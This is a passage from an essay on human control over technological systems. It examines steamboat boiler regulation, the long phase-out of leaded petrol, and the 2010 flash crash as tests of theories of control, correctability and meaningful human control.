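The best reply for Ellul is that competition and measurement take the choice away again. Imagine ten owners on one river, all using boiler A. One of them reads about the *Moselle* and installs B. His costs go up by a fifth, so he has to charge more or earn less. The shippers, who risk only their cargo in an explosion, send their freight with the other nine. After two bad years he sells his boat to someone who puts boiler A back. All ten owners may privately agree that B is the better boiler, but the boats on the river will still use A. Ellul's automatism, the claim that nobody really chooses once one method has proved more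 efficient, then needs no mysterious force behind it, because competition drives out the owners who measure efficiency differently.

Competition rewards what customers can measure. A shipper in 1840 could compare freight rates, but a passenger could not compare risks, so safety dropped out of the comparison. As late as 1949, Hunter complained that he could not work out the danger per mile because nobody knew how many miles people had travelled. Langlois and colleagues point out that even a careful visual inspection of a boiler was nearly useless without a pressure test. The owners' vote of confidence therefore meant little, since the voters had no idea which boats were dangerous.

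The success of the 1852 law partly supports this reply. Safety became part of the calculation again when the law turned it into something an inspector could read off a gauge or find stamped on a plate. A follower of Ellul could say that this was merely more technique, and that the calculation still left out things that no gauge could measure, such as the quiet of a river town.

But the argument from competition doesn't hold if somebody can set terms for all the competitors at once. If Congress bans boiler A, the conscientious owner no longer loses his customers to the other nine. Owners seem to have understood this. Langlois and colleagues note that steamboat owners and other businessmen pushed for the licensing of engineers, and suggest that they may have wanted to escape a trap in which each owner could save money by hiring an unqualified engineer, but all were worse off when everyone did.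 Competition kept any single owner from fixing the problem, which gave some owners a reason to want a law.

People also exaggerate how much competition limits their choices. In 1844 the British Parliament debated the working hours of women and children in factories. Feenberg quotes Sir James Graham, who warned that a shorter day would be "fatal" to manufacturers competing with foreign rivals. Parliament limited the hours anyway, and over the following decades children left the factories for schools. British industry did not collapse. Factories had built machines to suit the height of children, and engineers later designed new ones for adults.

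The same debate is evidence against the claim that whatever cannot be measured gets ignored. Lord Ashley, who led the campaign for shorter hours, appealed to motherhood, the family and the order of nature, none of which he could measure. He was also outraged that factory women were forming clubs to drink, sing and smoke. Unmeasured values can get into the law, though some of them do not belong there. A harm that can be measured may also be neglected. People could count the dead after the *Helen McGregor* exploded, but effective regulation still took another 22 years.

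Whether the rest of the reply holds depends on how far the rule-maker's authority reaches. A steamboat operator on the Ohio could not escape Congress's rules by moving the boat to another country, but a shoe company can move its factory. Feenberg admits that globalisation lets companies use child labour abroad that they could not use at home. When competitors answer to different governments, each government faces the same problem as the conscientious owner. It can change what its own firms count as costs, but it risks losing their business to foreign firms that count fewer.

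### When optimising becomes a loss of control

Efficiency alone is not enough to put a system out of human control. People who optimise a river fleet for ton-miles per dollar do not threaten control, any more than a working thermostat does, as long as somebody can change the measure they optimise for or the boilers they are allowed to use.

The measure of efficiency must also leave out, or count too little, something that matters to the people whose purposes are at stake, and those people and anyone acting for them must be unable to correct this in time. Competition can prevent the correction if no authority covers all the competitors. The correction can also fail to happen because nobody knows that the harm is occurring or what causes it.

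By this standard, the steamboats were out of their passengers' control. A woman boarding at Louisville in 1840 could not inspect the boiler, and if she had business in New Orleans, she had few other ways to get there. Congress, however, could have copied a workable remedy from France, which had required pressure tests and a locked safety valve on high-pressure boilers since 1823. Disputes about the causes of explosions and about the Constitution delayed its use of a power it turned out to have.

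Even so, the power to make boilers safe did not guarantee quick results. Congress tried in 1838, but it chose a method that did not work and took fourteen years to replace it. According to Langlois and colleagues, explosions on the western rivers killed about 1,560 people from 1839 to 1852.

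## Leaded petrol and how recovery can be judged

Congress took 36 years to make steamboat boilers reasonably safe, and governments took almost a century to get lead out of petrol for cars. It seems wrong to treat a remedy that takes a century like a lift repair that takes an afternoon, although someone could argue that neither system was ever out of control because both problems were eventually remedied. By the second condition in Heystee's definition, a system is out of control only if there is no obvious possibility of subordinating it to human purposes. Leaded petrol is a good case for working out when such a possibility exists.

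The system consists of refiners, carmakers, filling stations, drivers and regulators. The most important purpose is the health of people who breathed the exhaust, especially children, though many of these people or their parents also wanted cheap, powerful cars. The control discussed here is mainly control by American governments, because leaded petrol began in the United States.

### Why refiners added lead

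In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air, and a spark ignites it. Squeezing the mixture harder gets more work out of each gallon. But if the piston squeezes it too hard, some of the mixture explodes before the flame from the spark reaches it. Drivers hear this as knocking, and it can wreck an engine.

Engadget's *Why America once leaded its gasoline*, an extract from a book by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, describes three ways to prevent knocking, which occurs when petrol explodes too early in the engine. Carmakers could keep compression low, as Ford did in the Model T, but this wasted fuel. They could build smaller, more efficient engines that ran on better petrol. Refiners could also use an additive. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon prevented knocking.

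Alcohol also prevented knocking, but refiners had to add far more of it, and no company could patent it. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* argues that Kettering, Midgley's superior, clearly did not think lead was the only option. Leaving aside the cost of the exhaust's effects, lead was the cheapest way to get more work from a gallon of petrol.

### A dispute that began with the first sales

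A filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first leaded petrol in February 1923. People had long known that lead was poisonous. The European Environment Agency traces the first description of its effects on the nerves to Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army. In October 1924 five men died after working with the additive, tetraethyl lead, at a refinery in New Jersey. BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* describes how Midgley, who had recently spent several months recovering from lead poisoning, washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters that month to show that it was safe.

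In May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference on the lead additive, and Ethyl, the company that sold it, suspended sales during the inquiry that followed. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. A committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio, and in January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause harm that such a short study could not detect, and wanted the research to continue. Sales resumed, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research.

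Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, led much of this work. *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (McEvoy, 1979) explains his reasoning. Kehoe thought that lead was harmful only above 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. He found up to 15 micrograms in Mexican villagers who lived far from industry, and inferred that this amount was natural and therefore safe. City dwellers did not have much more, so he thought they were safe too. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that the natural level was probably far lower, perhaps 0.2 micrograms. If Patterson was right, the villagers were also contaminated, and Kehoe had no unpolluted group to compare with the city dwellers.

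The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, when, by its account, refiners were using about 200,000 tons of lead a year. From July 1974 the larger filling stations had to offer an unleaded grade. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985) describes a much sharper cut, which lowered the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986. A complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

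Other countries stopped selling leaded petrol at different times. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) dates the worldwide end of sales for road vehicles to July 2021, when filling stations in Algeria stopped supplying it. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### What the blood samples showed

The best evidence about the early phase-down comes from a national health survey that ran from 1976 to 1980. CDC's *Blood-Lead Levels in U.S. Population* describes its design as a stratified, multistage probability cluster sample of households. This means that statisticians grouped similar areas of the country, picked areas at random from each group, then picked households and people within them. The results could represent the civilian population outside institutions such as prisons. Laboratories measured lead in the blood of 9,832 people.

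*National Estimates of Blood Lead Levels* (Mahaffey, Annest and colleagues, 1982) reported that only 22 percent of Americans aged six months to 74 years had less than 10 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood. About 2 percent had 30 or more. Most Americans were therefore well below Kehoe's limit of 80 but had at least 50 times the level that Patterson considered natural.

Annest, Pirkle and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Levels between 1976 and 1980*, found that the average blood lead level then fell by 37 percent in four years. The drop was 5.4 micrograms, which implies a fall from about 14.6 to 9.2. The amount of lead in petrol fell by about half over the same period.

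The survey teams travelled, so the people they examined in 1980 lived in different areas from those examined in 1976. Annest and colleagues therefore adjusted for factors including region, season, income and degree of urbanisation, and the fall in blood lead remained. They also thought that changes in paint or diet were unlikely to explain it. However, the survey began after some new cars had switched to unleaded petrol, so even its earliest readings probably understate blood lead levels before the phase-down.

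Pirkle, Brody and colleagues (1994) found that the average had fallen to 2.8 micrograms by 1988–91. One reason was the reduction of lead in petrol, and another was that food companies had stopped sealing cans with lead solder.

These measurements show exposure but not harm. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman published a study of lead in children's discarded milk teeth. Sutton, a historian of chemistry, reports that the more exposed children had worse school records and average IQ scores four points lower. Children who live near heavy traffic are often poorer, so it was hard to separate the effects of lead from those of poverty. The lead industry attacked the findings, but later studies in several countries supported them.

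### Collingridge's dilemma

The case looks like an example of the problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), that a technology is easy to change only before people know what harm it does. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow". One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

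Leaded petrol fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Nobody could prove in 1925 that exhaust fumes harmed the public, but Henderson had described the danger quite accurately, and officials could have paid for independent research. They remained ignorant for so long partly because they left the subject to Kehoe.

Genus and Stirling report that the "Kehoe problem" in Collingridge's discussion of lead is the tendency of a few experts to dominate a field. Kehoe's findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure, and there were few independent scientists to correct it. What people know about a technology at a given stage therefore depends on who is doing the research, as well as on how old the technology is.

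More research might not have settled the question quickly. McEvoy, whose thesis Collingridge supervised, wrote in 1979 that most of the evidence of harm from everyday exposure was barely even circumstantial. He thought governments might have to act anyway, because any damage to children's intelligence could be permanent by the time scientists had proof. He compared the cost of removing lead to an insurance premium, which a government might reasonably find too high.

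### How easily people can correct a decision

Since people often cannot foresee a technology's harms, Collingridge advised them to prefer decisions they can correct. He used several measures of how easily people can correct a decision, including how quickly and cheaply they can discover a mistake. The control cost is what they must spend to apply the remedy, and the response time is how long the remedy takes to work. The error cost is the harm the mistake does in the meantime. He also valued flexibility, which means that people still have other options and have not sunk too much money into any single one.

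Leaded petrol did badly on most of these measures, even though leaving lead out of the next batch sounds easy. Its poor performance would have been hard to see in 1925. The mistake was hard to discover because small amounts of lead cause no symptoms that a doctor would recognise. The response time was also long, because cars last for many years and bones store lead. Georgia Tech notes that bones release lead into the blood for years after exposure ends. There was little flexibility. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) says that 90 percent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

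A ban in 1925 would have been much easier to correct. If it had proved unnecessary, drivers would have wasted some fuel until the government lifted it. So by Collingridge's measures, the ban was the better choice even for someone who thought lead was probably safe.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, object that taking these criteria seriously could mean that nobody develops new technologies. This is a fair objection to using the criteria as a veto. Electricity would have failed them too, since a country that depends on it cannot easily go back. But the government could have taken a middle course between banning leaded petrol and letting it spread unchecked, by allowing sales for five years and testing the blood of the same garage workers every year at its own expense.

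### Why the cost of change rose and then fell

The American historian Thomas Hughes used "technological momentum" to describe how a system becomes harder to redirect as it grows. As more people, machines and organisations come to depend on the system, society has less influence over it and is more influenced by it. One of his examples was hydrogenation, a way of making chemicals by combining hydrogen with other substances at high pressure. German chemists first used such methods to make ammonia. Their company had acquired skilled staff and expensive equipment for this work, and it looked for other uses for them, including making petrol from coal. That project was so costly that in 1933 the company made an agreement with the Nazi government to keep it going.

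Lead gained momentum in a similar way. Carmakers roughly doubled the compression of American engines between the 1920s and the 1960s because refiners could supply leaded fuel that did not knock. Refiners planned their plants around lead, so removing it came to mean changing both the engines and the refineries. The Oxford Lead Symposium quotes a speaker who agreed that people would be better off without lead from exhausts, but said this would require lower-octane petrol and lower-compression engines, which would have their own problems.

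Momentum is a weaker idea than autonomy, because Hughes thought that mature systems were hard but still possible to steer. In the case of lead, change also became easier again once it had begun. From 1975 most new American cars needed unleaded petrol. TIME's *Putting the Knock on Lead* reported in 1985 that leaded petrol still made up about 45 percent of sales, but that share was shrinking every year as people scrapped old cars. The EPA's economists expected the 1985 cut to cost refiners about $600 million in 1986, or roughly half a cent per gallon sold. They thought drivers would save more than that on repairs, because lead corrodes exhaust pipes and fouls spark plugs.

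The EPA also helped keep the cost down by letting refiners trade their lead allowances. A refiner that could remove lead cheaply could sell its spare allowance to one that could not. Newell and Kerr (2003), in *Policy induced technology adoption*, followed American refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found evidence that this trading led to more efficient decisions about new equipment. A late correction need not be expensive if people have already begun to replace the things that depend on the technology.

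### Three dates, three verdicts

The possibility of recovery looked very different in 1925, 1965 and 1985:

| | 1925 | 1965 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could act** | Cities, states and Congress | Mainly Congress and the states | The EPA, under existing law |
| **How fast** | Almost at once, since sales had stopped | Probably 10 to 20 years | Less than a year for a 90 percent cut |
| **At what cost** | Some wasted fuel | New engines and refinery equipment | About half a cent a gallon |
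| **Harm meanwhile** | Small outside the factories | Lead exposure for a generation of children | Continued exposure, at a lower level |

In 1925 leaded petrol was still within American control. The Surgeon General had no power to ban it, but states and cities did, and some had already done so. Sales were suspended, so states and cities only had to keep them from resuming. They did not do this, because most officials believed the committee. Similarly, the owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have stopped the line but did not know that he should.

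Whether leaded petrol was still under human control in 1965 depends on how soon the lead had to be gone. Congress could have started a phase-out that year and expected to finish it by the 1980s, so the system was under control if the goal was to get lead out of the air eventually. But it was already too late to protect a child born in Los Angeles that year, who would be most vulnerable over the next few years, because nothing Congress did could replace the city's cars in time.

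Congress also had little reason to act, because its usual advisers still thought the exposure was safe. In 1959 the Public Health Service had agreed to let Ethyl raise the maximum amount of its additive by a third. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that control requires legal authority and political support as well as technical competence. In 1965 the remedy was technically simple, but no federal agency had the authority to order it and few politicians wanted it.

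By 1985 the EPA had the authority, the evidence and an affordable remedy. According to Wilson's article, the agency forecast that the new limit would spare 172,000 children from harmful effects in 1986 alone. Every year of delay therefore did measurable harm, but the network was clearly under the agency's control. Regaining control of a system stops further harm but does not necessarily undo past harm, and the EPA could do nothing for adults who had grown up in the 1960s.

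The EPA also had authority only in the United States. Drivers in some countries went on buying leaded petrol for another 36 years. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began its campaign to end leaded petrol worldwide in 2002, and estimates that success will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths. The number is uncertain, but any judgement of the recovery as of 1985 would have to be much less favourable for the world than for the United States.

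Recovery is therefore a matter of degree. Heystee's condition requires a yes or no, and either answer could be defended for leaded petrol in 1965. It would be more informative to say who could act, how long the remedy would take, what it would cost, and how much harm would happen first. Anyone who still needs a yes or no could ask whether the harm done in the meantime would defeat the purpose they were trying to protect. By that test, a remedy that takes 15 years may come soon enough to clean a city's air but too late to protect a child who lives there now.

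### Did technique only correct technique?

Ellul could reply that none of this was human control. From 1975, carmakers fitted most new American cars with catalytic converters, which use platinum to break down other pollutants in the exhaust. Chemistry World's *The rise and fall of leaded petrol* explains that lead stops the platinum from working. Green Car Reports' *Leaded gasoline taken off sale 20 years ago this month* suggests that this may have mattered to regulators as much as public concern about lead did. On this view, engineers removed one technique because it interfered with a newer one.

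This leaves out why cars had converters. *Milestones*, a history of American vehicle pollution rules, notes that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 percent less pollution by 1975. A converter makes a car more expensive and does little for the buyer, so carmakers competing on price and performance had no reason to fit one. They fitted converters because Congress had decided that cleaner air was worth the expense and had imposed the same limits on all of them.

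The law did not require catalytic converters. Honda met the 1975 limits with an engine that burned its fuel more completely, needed no converter and could run on leaded petrol. If every carmaker had chosen that design, the law would have given refiners no reason to remove lead.

Converters also cannot explain the whole phase-down. Cars with converters needed filling stations to sell an unleaded grade, but did not need refiners to take lead out of the other grades. The EPA ordered refiners to do that as well, mainly to protect health. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule, holding that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of actual harm. The EPA made the 1985 cut partly because some drivers were damaging their converters by filling up with cheaper leaded petrol, and partly because of the evidence about lead's effects on children.

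Ellul's reply is partly right about the timing. The first US federal rules came before Needleman's study and the national blood survey. If lead had not also damaged the platinum in catalytic converters, which the law had made carmakers install, the health argument might have taken years longer to succeed. Britain was not rushing to fit converters, and the Lawther report of 1980, an official review there, reached no clear conclusions about whether small amounts of lead affected children's intelligence.

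The catalytic converter fits Ellul's complaint about remedies that leave the cause in place, because the engine still produces the exhaust that the converter cleans. But taking lead out of petrol removed the cause of lead pollution from cars. Ellul could still point out that people remained dependent on cars, and Americans drove more than twice as many miles in 1996 as in 1970.

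## The 2010 flash crash and two accounts of control

Governments had decades to act against leaded petrol, but on 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, so the outcome depended mostly on instructions people had already given their computers. The crash is a good case for comparing two accounts of control. In the first, people have control if they can set goals and reach them. In the second, people control a system if it responds to their reasons and someone can answer for what it does.

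The crash spread through a network of exchanges, trading firms, investors and regulators, where programs did most of the trading. Investors wanted to buy and sell at prices close to what other people thought the companies were worth. Exchanges and regulators wanted the market in general to trade at such prices, but each had authority over only part of it.

### From 2:32 to 3:00

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by the two agencies that regulated these markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Traders were already nervous about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had fallen about 2.5 percent, and there were far fewer orders to buy than in the morning.

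At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. If prices fell, the company's gains on the contracts would offset some of its losses on the shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the official summary, quotes a New York Times article in which officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed.

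The fund company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, such a program tries to sell 900 in the next. If trading then rises to 40,000, it tries to sell 3,600, even if prices are collapsing and the extra trades are only dealers passing the same contracts back and forth.

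High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. The fund company's program responded to the extra trading by selling faster, and the price fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. The high-frequency firms then began trading rapidly with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7 percent.

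At 2:45:28 a safety device at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. More buyers appeared, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The fund company's program continued until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising.

The fall had meanwhile spread to shares, because arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, were buying cheap E-Minis and selling shares. Many firms that normally buy and sell shares all day had programmed their computers to stop trading if prices moved too far. At about 2:45 the computers did so, and staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen almost tenfold and they could keep up with only some of the shares.

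Market makers are firms that commit to quoting prices at which they will buy and sell. Those that did not want to trade that afternoon still had to post quotes, so they or the exchanges posted "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at a penny or to sell at $100,000. Once the ordinary orders ran out, customers' orders went through at these prices. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, sold for a penny a few minutes after trading at around $40.

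Most shares were back at sensible prices by 3:00. Over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades were at least 60 percent away from it. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, agreed to cancel all of those trades. The main indices closed down about 3 percent.

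The investigators did not find that anyone had meant to cause the crash. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the New York Times's summary that the plunge came from one firm's attempt to hedge, not from manipulation. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". In 2015, however, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home in London, with spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Prosecutors said that his fake orders had contributed to the crash, but he had stopped placing them shortly before the steepest fall, and many economists doubt that they mattered much. Even if the prosecutors were right, he was trying to profit from small price movements, not to bring down the market.

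### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues, who propose the goal-based account, add that the goals must be plausibly attainable and that people must achieve them reliably. This excludes luck, because someone who buys a lottery ticket may win but cannot do so reliably. The goals must also not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody gets credit for what would have happened anyway. Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goal the "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach it the "system". The two can overlap, as when a teacher is part of the method by which her class learns.

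Chin and colleagues think control has four requirements, one of which is that the entity can set goals, and set new ones when the old ones fail. Their example is a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport. If she can book a later flight, she has lost control over which plane she catches but not over whether she has a holiday. The exchanges met this requirement on 6 May. When they failed to prevent trades at absurd prices, they adopted the more modest goal of cancelling them. The fund company's program could not change its goal, a share of the trading volume, however far the price fell.

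Control also requires a working loop in which the system senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and then senses the effect. Good decisions depend on a good model of the surroundings. The fund company's program in effect treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. This is often true, but it was false that afternoon, and the program's own sales added to the volume it was measuring. Chin and colleagues describe a similar fault in a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker. The sound from the loudspeaker goes back into the microphone and comes out louder each time.

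Traders also had trouble sensing what was happening. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange published its quotes in 1,665 securities with delays of 5 to 20 seconds or more. The CFTC and SEC staff found that uncertainty about the data affected how traders behaved, but they did not think late data were the main cause of the crash.

The third requirement is requisite variety, a term from the English psychiatrist and cybernetician Ross Ashby. A system must have enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Suppose, for example, that 12 kinds of disturbance can hit a market, that an exchange has 3 possible responses, and that each response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. Each response can then produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so the 3 responses together can produce it for at most 3 disturbances.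 The exchange therefore has to accept at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, it needs 12 responses.

Nobody can count a real exchange's responses this neatly, but the idea helps explain why some shares did worse than the E-Mini. The futures exchange had a suitable response to a price falling too fast for buyers to keep up. It could pause trading for a few seconds. Nobody could pause trading in a single share on every exchange at once. The New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a share on its own exchange, but trading continued on others. Circuit breakers could have stopped the whole market, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger them.

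Chin and colleagues also distinguish between intrinsic variety, what a system can do, and effective variety, what it will do. The fund company could do more than it did in May. In an earlier sale of at least the same size, it had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. In May it chose a program that ignored both, and the sale took 20 minutes.

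Finally, the goals of a system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with one another and with the goals of whoever is trying to control the system. Chin and colleagues mention two Amazon booksellers whose pricing programs interacted until the price of a book they both listed passed $23 million, which nobody would pay. Both programs followed their owners' instructions. Similarly, on 6 May the fund company wanted to finish its sale, the high-frequency firms wanted to hold few contracts, and the market makers wanted to avoid risks they did not understand. Each goal was reasonable, but together they left hardly anyone willing to buy.

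Stub quotes are an example of what Chin and colleagues call a misaligned proxy. Regulators wanted someone to be willing to trade at all times, but their rules only required a quote, so an offer to buy at a penny was enough. Similarly, a delivery driver who gets a bonus for scanning each parcel at the right address could earn it by scanning the parcels there and then keeping them.

Poor alignment probably explains why falling prices caused further falls, and insufficient variety explains why some shares fell so far. But the four requirements overlap, as Chin and colleagues accept, and one could also blame the whole crash on bad decisions by programs. The list is therefore more useful for finding things to repair than for finding the cause of a failure. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause, across all American markets, for any S&P 500 share that had moved 10 percent in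 the previous five minutes. This gave the authorities a response they had lacked. Later that year the SEC banned stub quotes, which brought market makers' obligations closer to what the regulators wanted from them.

### Control for whom, and of what?

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, stated that its markets "functioned properly" all day and that its safety devices had worked as designed. It also pointed out that the fund company's sale made up less than 9 percent of E-Mini trading during the period of the sale. If the exchange's goal was to stop a sudden fall in its own contracts from getting worse, it was in control. Someone whose shares had sold for a penny would disagree that markets functioned properly, but she would be judging the stock market, and by a different goal.

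Both could be right under Chin and colleagues' definition of control. They describe control as a function *f* that takes a goal *g* and a system *s*, where *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it. Someone is in control of a goal if they have a system available for which the answer is "yes". One person can therefore be in control of a goal when another isn't, because they have different systems. The same person can also be in control of one goal but not another, even if one is a step towards the other.

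Suppose an investor owned a share worth $40 at 2:40 and had placed a stop-loss order, which told her broker to sell it if the price fell to $36, to limit her loss to about 10 percent. Once the price reached $36, the order sold the share for the best price on offer, which was a penny. She achieved her lower-level goal of selling after the price fell to $36, but not her higher-level goal of limiting her loss. The exchanges cancelled the sale that evening, so she got her share back. If the share had sold for $18 instead, the sale would have stood and she would have lost 55 percent of its 2:40 value.

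The high-frequency firms controlled how many contracts they held, since they stayed within their usual limits throughout. The regulators and stock exchanges lost control of prices between about 2:40 and 3:00, though they had largely undone the worst trades by the end of the day. When people say the market was out of control, they probably mean that nobody with public responsibility for it could keep prices sensible during those 20 minutes. This was true of the stock market but less true of the futures market, where the exchange had prepared for such a fall and its device worked.

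### Tracking and tracing

At 2:45:28, a device stopped trading without an official's decision, following a rule that people had written earlier. Whether this was human control depends on how closely people have to be involved.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven addressed this question in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Campaigners against autonomous weapons had been demanding "meaningful human control" over them, but there was no agreed definition of the term. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a person can press the button and still lack meaningful control. For example, a soldier who approves targets faster than he can check them has very little control over the weapon. They also think people can have control without always being present, because a system can carry out their intentions while they are elsewhere.

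Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The tracing condition requires that people can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

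Both conditions come from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. A very drunk driver cannot respond to a child in the road, so at the moment of the accident he fails something like the tracking condition. But he is still to blame, because we can trace the accident to his decision to drink before driving, which he made while sober.

The fund company's program failed to track its owner's reasons. The company wanted to protect its investors from losses, so it had good reason to slow its sale when the sale was making a price collapse worse, but the program sped up. The program did meet the tracing condition. According to the New York Times article in *Flash Crash report released*, Barclays Capital supplied the program but Waddell & Reed chose the settings, and the company's earlier, slower sale suggests that it could have known better.

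The pause in E-Mini trading met both conditions. It came when there were strong reasons to stop trading, and the exchange had designed it for such moments and could answer for the result.

The trading firms' automatic stops also tracked their owners' reasons, because the firms did not want to trade in a market they did not understand. But when many firms stopped at once, they removed most of the buyers, and Accenture shares sold for a penny, though no investor had any reason to think they were worth so little. A network as a whole can therefore fail to track anyone's reasons even when each part tracks its own owner's.

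Tracing is also difficult for the network as a whole, because it would require someone in a position to understand how the fund company's program, the high-frequency firms and the arbitrageurs would affect one another. Regulators had formed a joint committee before the crash because the futures and stock markets were becoming more closely connected. Some officials therefore knew of the general danger, but that is much less than knowing what the markets would do. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from 18 May and final ones from 30 September, so investigators took almost five months to explain less than half an hour of trading.

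The table compares the verdicts that result from applying the two accounts to the official findings. The people who proposed the accounts might apply them differently.

| | Could people reach their goals? | Did it track their reasons? | Can someone answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The fund company's program** | Partly: it sold everything, but at prices it had helped to push down | No | Yes |
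| **The high-frequency firms' programs** | Yes: they kept their holdings small | Yes, their owners' reasons | Yes |
| **The pause in E-Mini trading** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **The stock market, 2:40 to 3:00** | No, if the goal was sensible prices | No | Doubtful |

The two accounts mostly agree here, but they would disagree if Sarao had caused the whole crash single-handedly and had known exactly what he was doing. People could then have traced the crash to someone who understood it, but the authorities would have had no more control over prices than they did. Tracing helps people decide whom to blame or sue, and it may make owners more careful next time, but it does not put a system under control.

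An exchange might keep prices orderly for ten years with a program that works very well and that nobody understands. On the goal-based account, the exchange has control if the program is reliable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would deny that this is meaningful human control. They could fairly object that nobody can tell when such a program will stop working, but Chin and colleagues could accept this as a reason to doubt that it is reliable. The remaining disagreement is mainly about responsibility. It seems right that people who lose money because of a program should have somebody to complain to, even if the program usually works, but this is a demand for accountability more than for control.

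The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons a system must track. If the fund company had wanted to sell at any price, its program would have tracked the company's reasons perfectly, and the crash would still have happened.

### Is every failed plan a loss of control?

If control is the ability to achieve goals, a family seems to have lost control when rain spoils its picnic. The definition would then be so broad that every disappointment counts as a loss of control.

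Chin and colleagues can reply that a goal needs only to be plausibly attainable, and that everybody fails to reach some goals. In their notation, *f*(*g*, *s*) can be "yes" for a goal that is never achieved, as long as the plan had a good chance. It also matters whether people can set a new goal afterwards, and a family that moves its picnic indoors has lost very little. Control comes in degrees, so Chin and colleagues could even call the rain a small loss of control without damaging their theory.

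This reply works well for the crash. Someone who bought shares in the morning and found them 3 percent down at the close took an ordinary loss. The investor with the stop-loss order had a different problem, because she was relying on a system that could not do what she wanted when buyers disappeared.

The definition has a more serious weakness in the opposite direction. Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets a goal determine what counts as plausible and reliable, so people can count as being in control by aiming low. CME Group's statement comes close to this, because asking whether its devices had worked as designed let the company report success on an afternoon when the price of E-Minis had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes. The remedy, as with "normal" states in Dennett's definition, is to fix the standard beforehand. This is fairly easy for the SEC, because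 American law had long made it responsible for fair and orderly markets.

### Can anyone do more than disturb a market?

Watson and Brezovec think that outsiders can disturb a social system but never control it, so they would reject both accounts as applied to markets. Chin and colleagues report that Watson and Brezovec instead recommend "attunement," or intervening in ways that fit how the system already works.

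The pause in Chicago fits this description quite well. The exchange could stop trading, but it could not order anyone to buy E-Minis and had to rely on traders to reconsider. The pause calmed traders there, but a similar measure probably frightened them in China. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before it could shut. The regulator suspended the rule that week.

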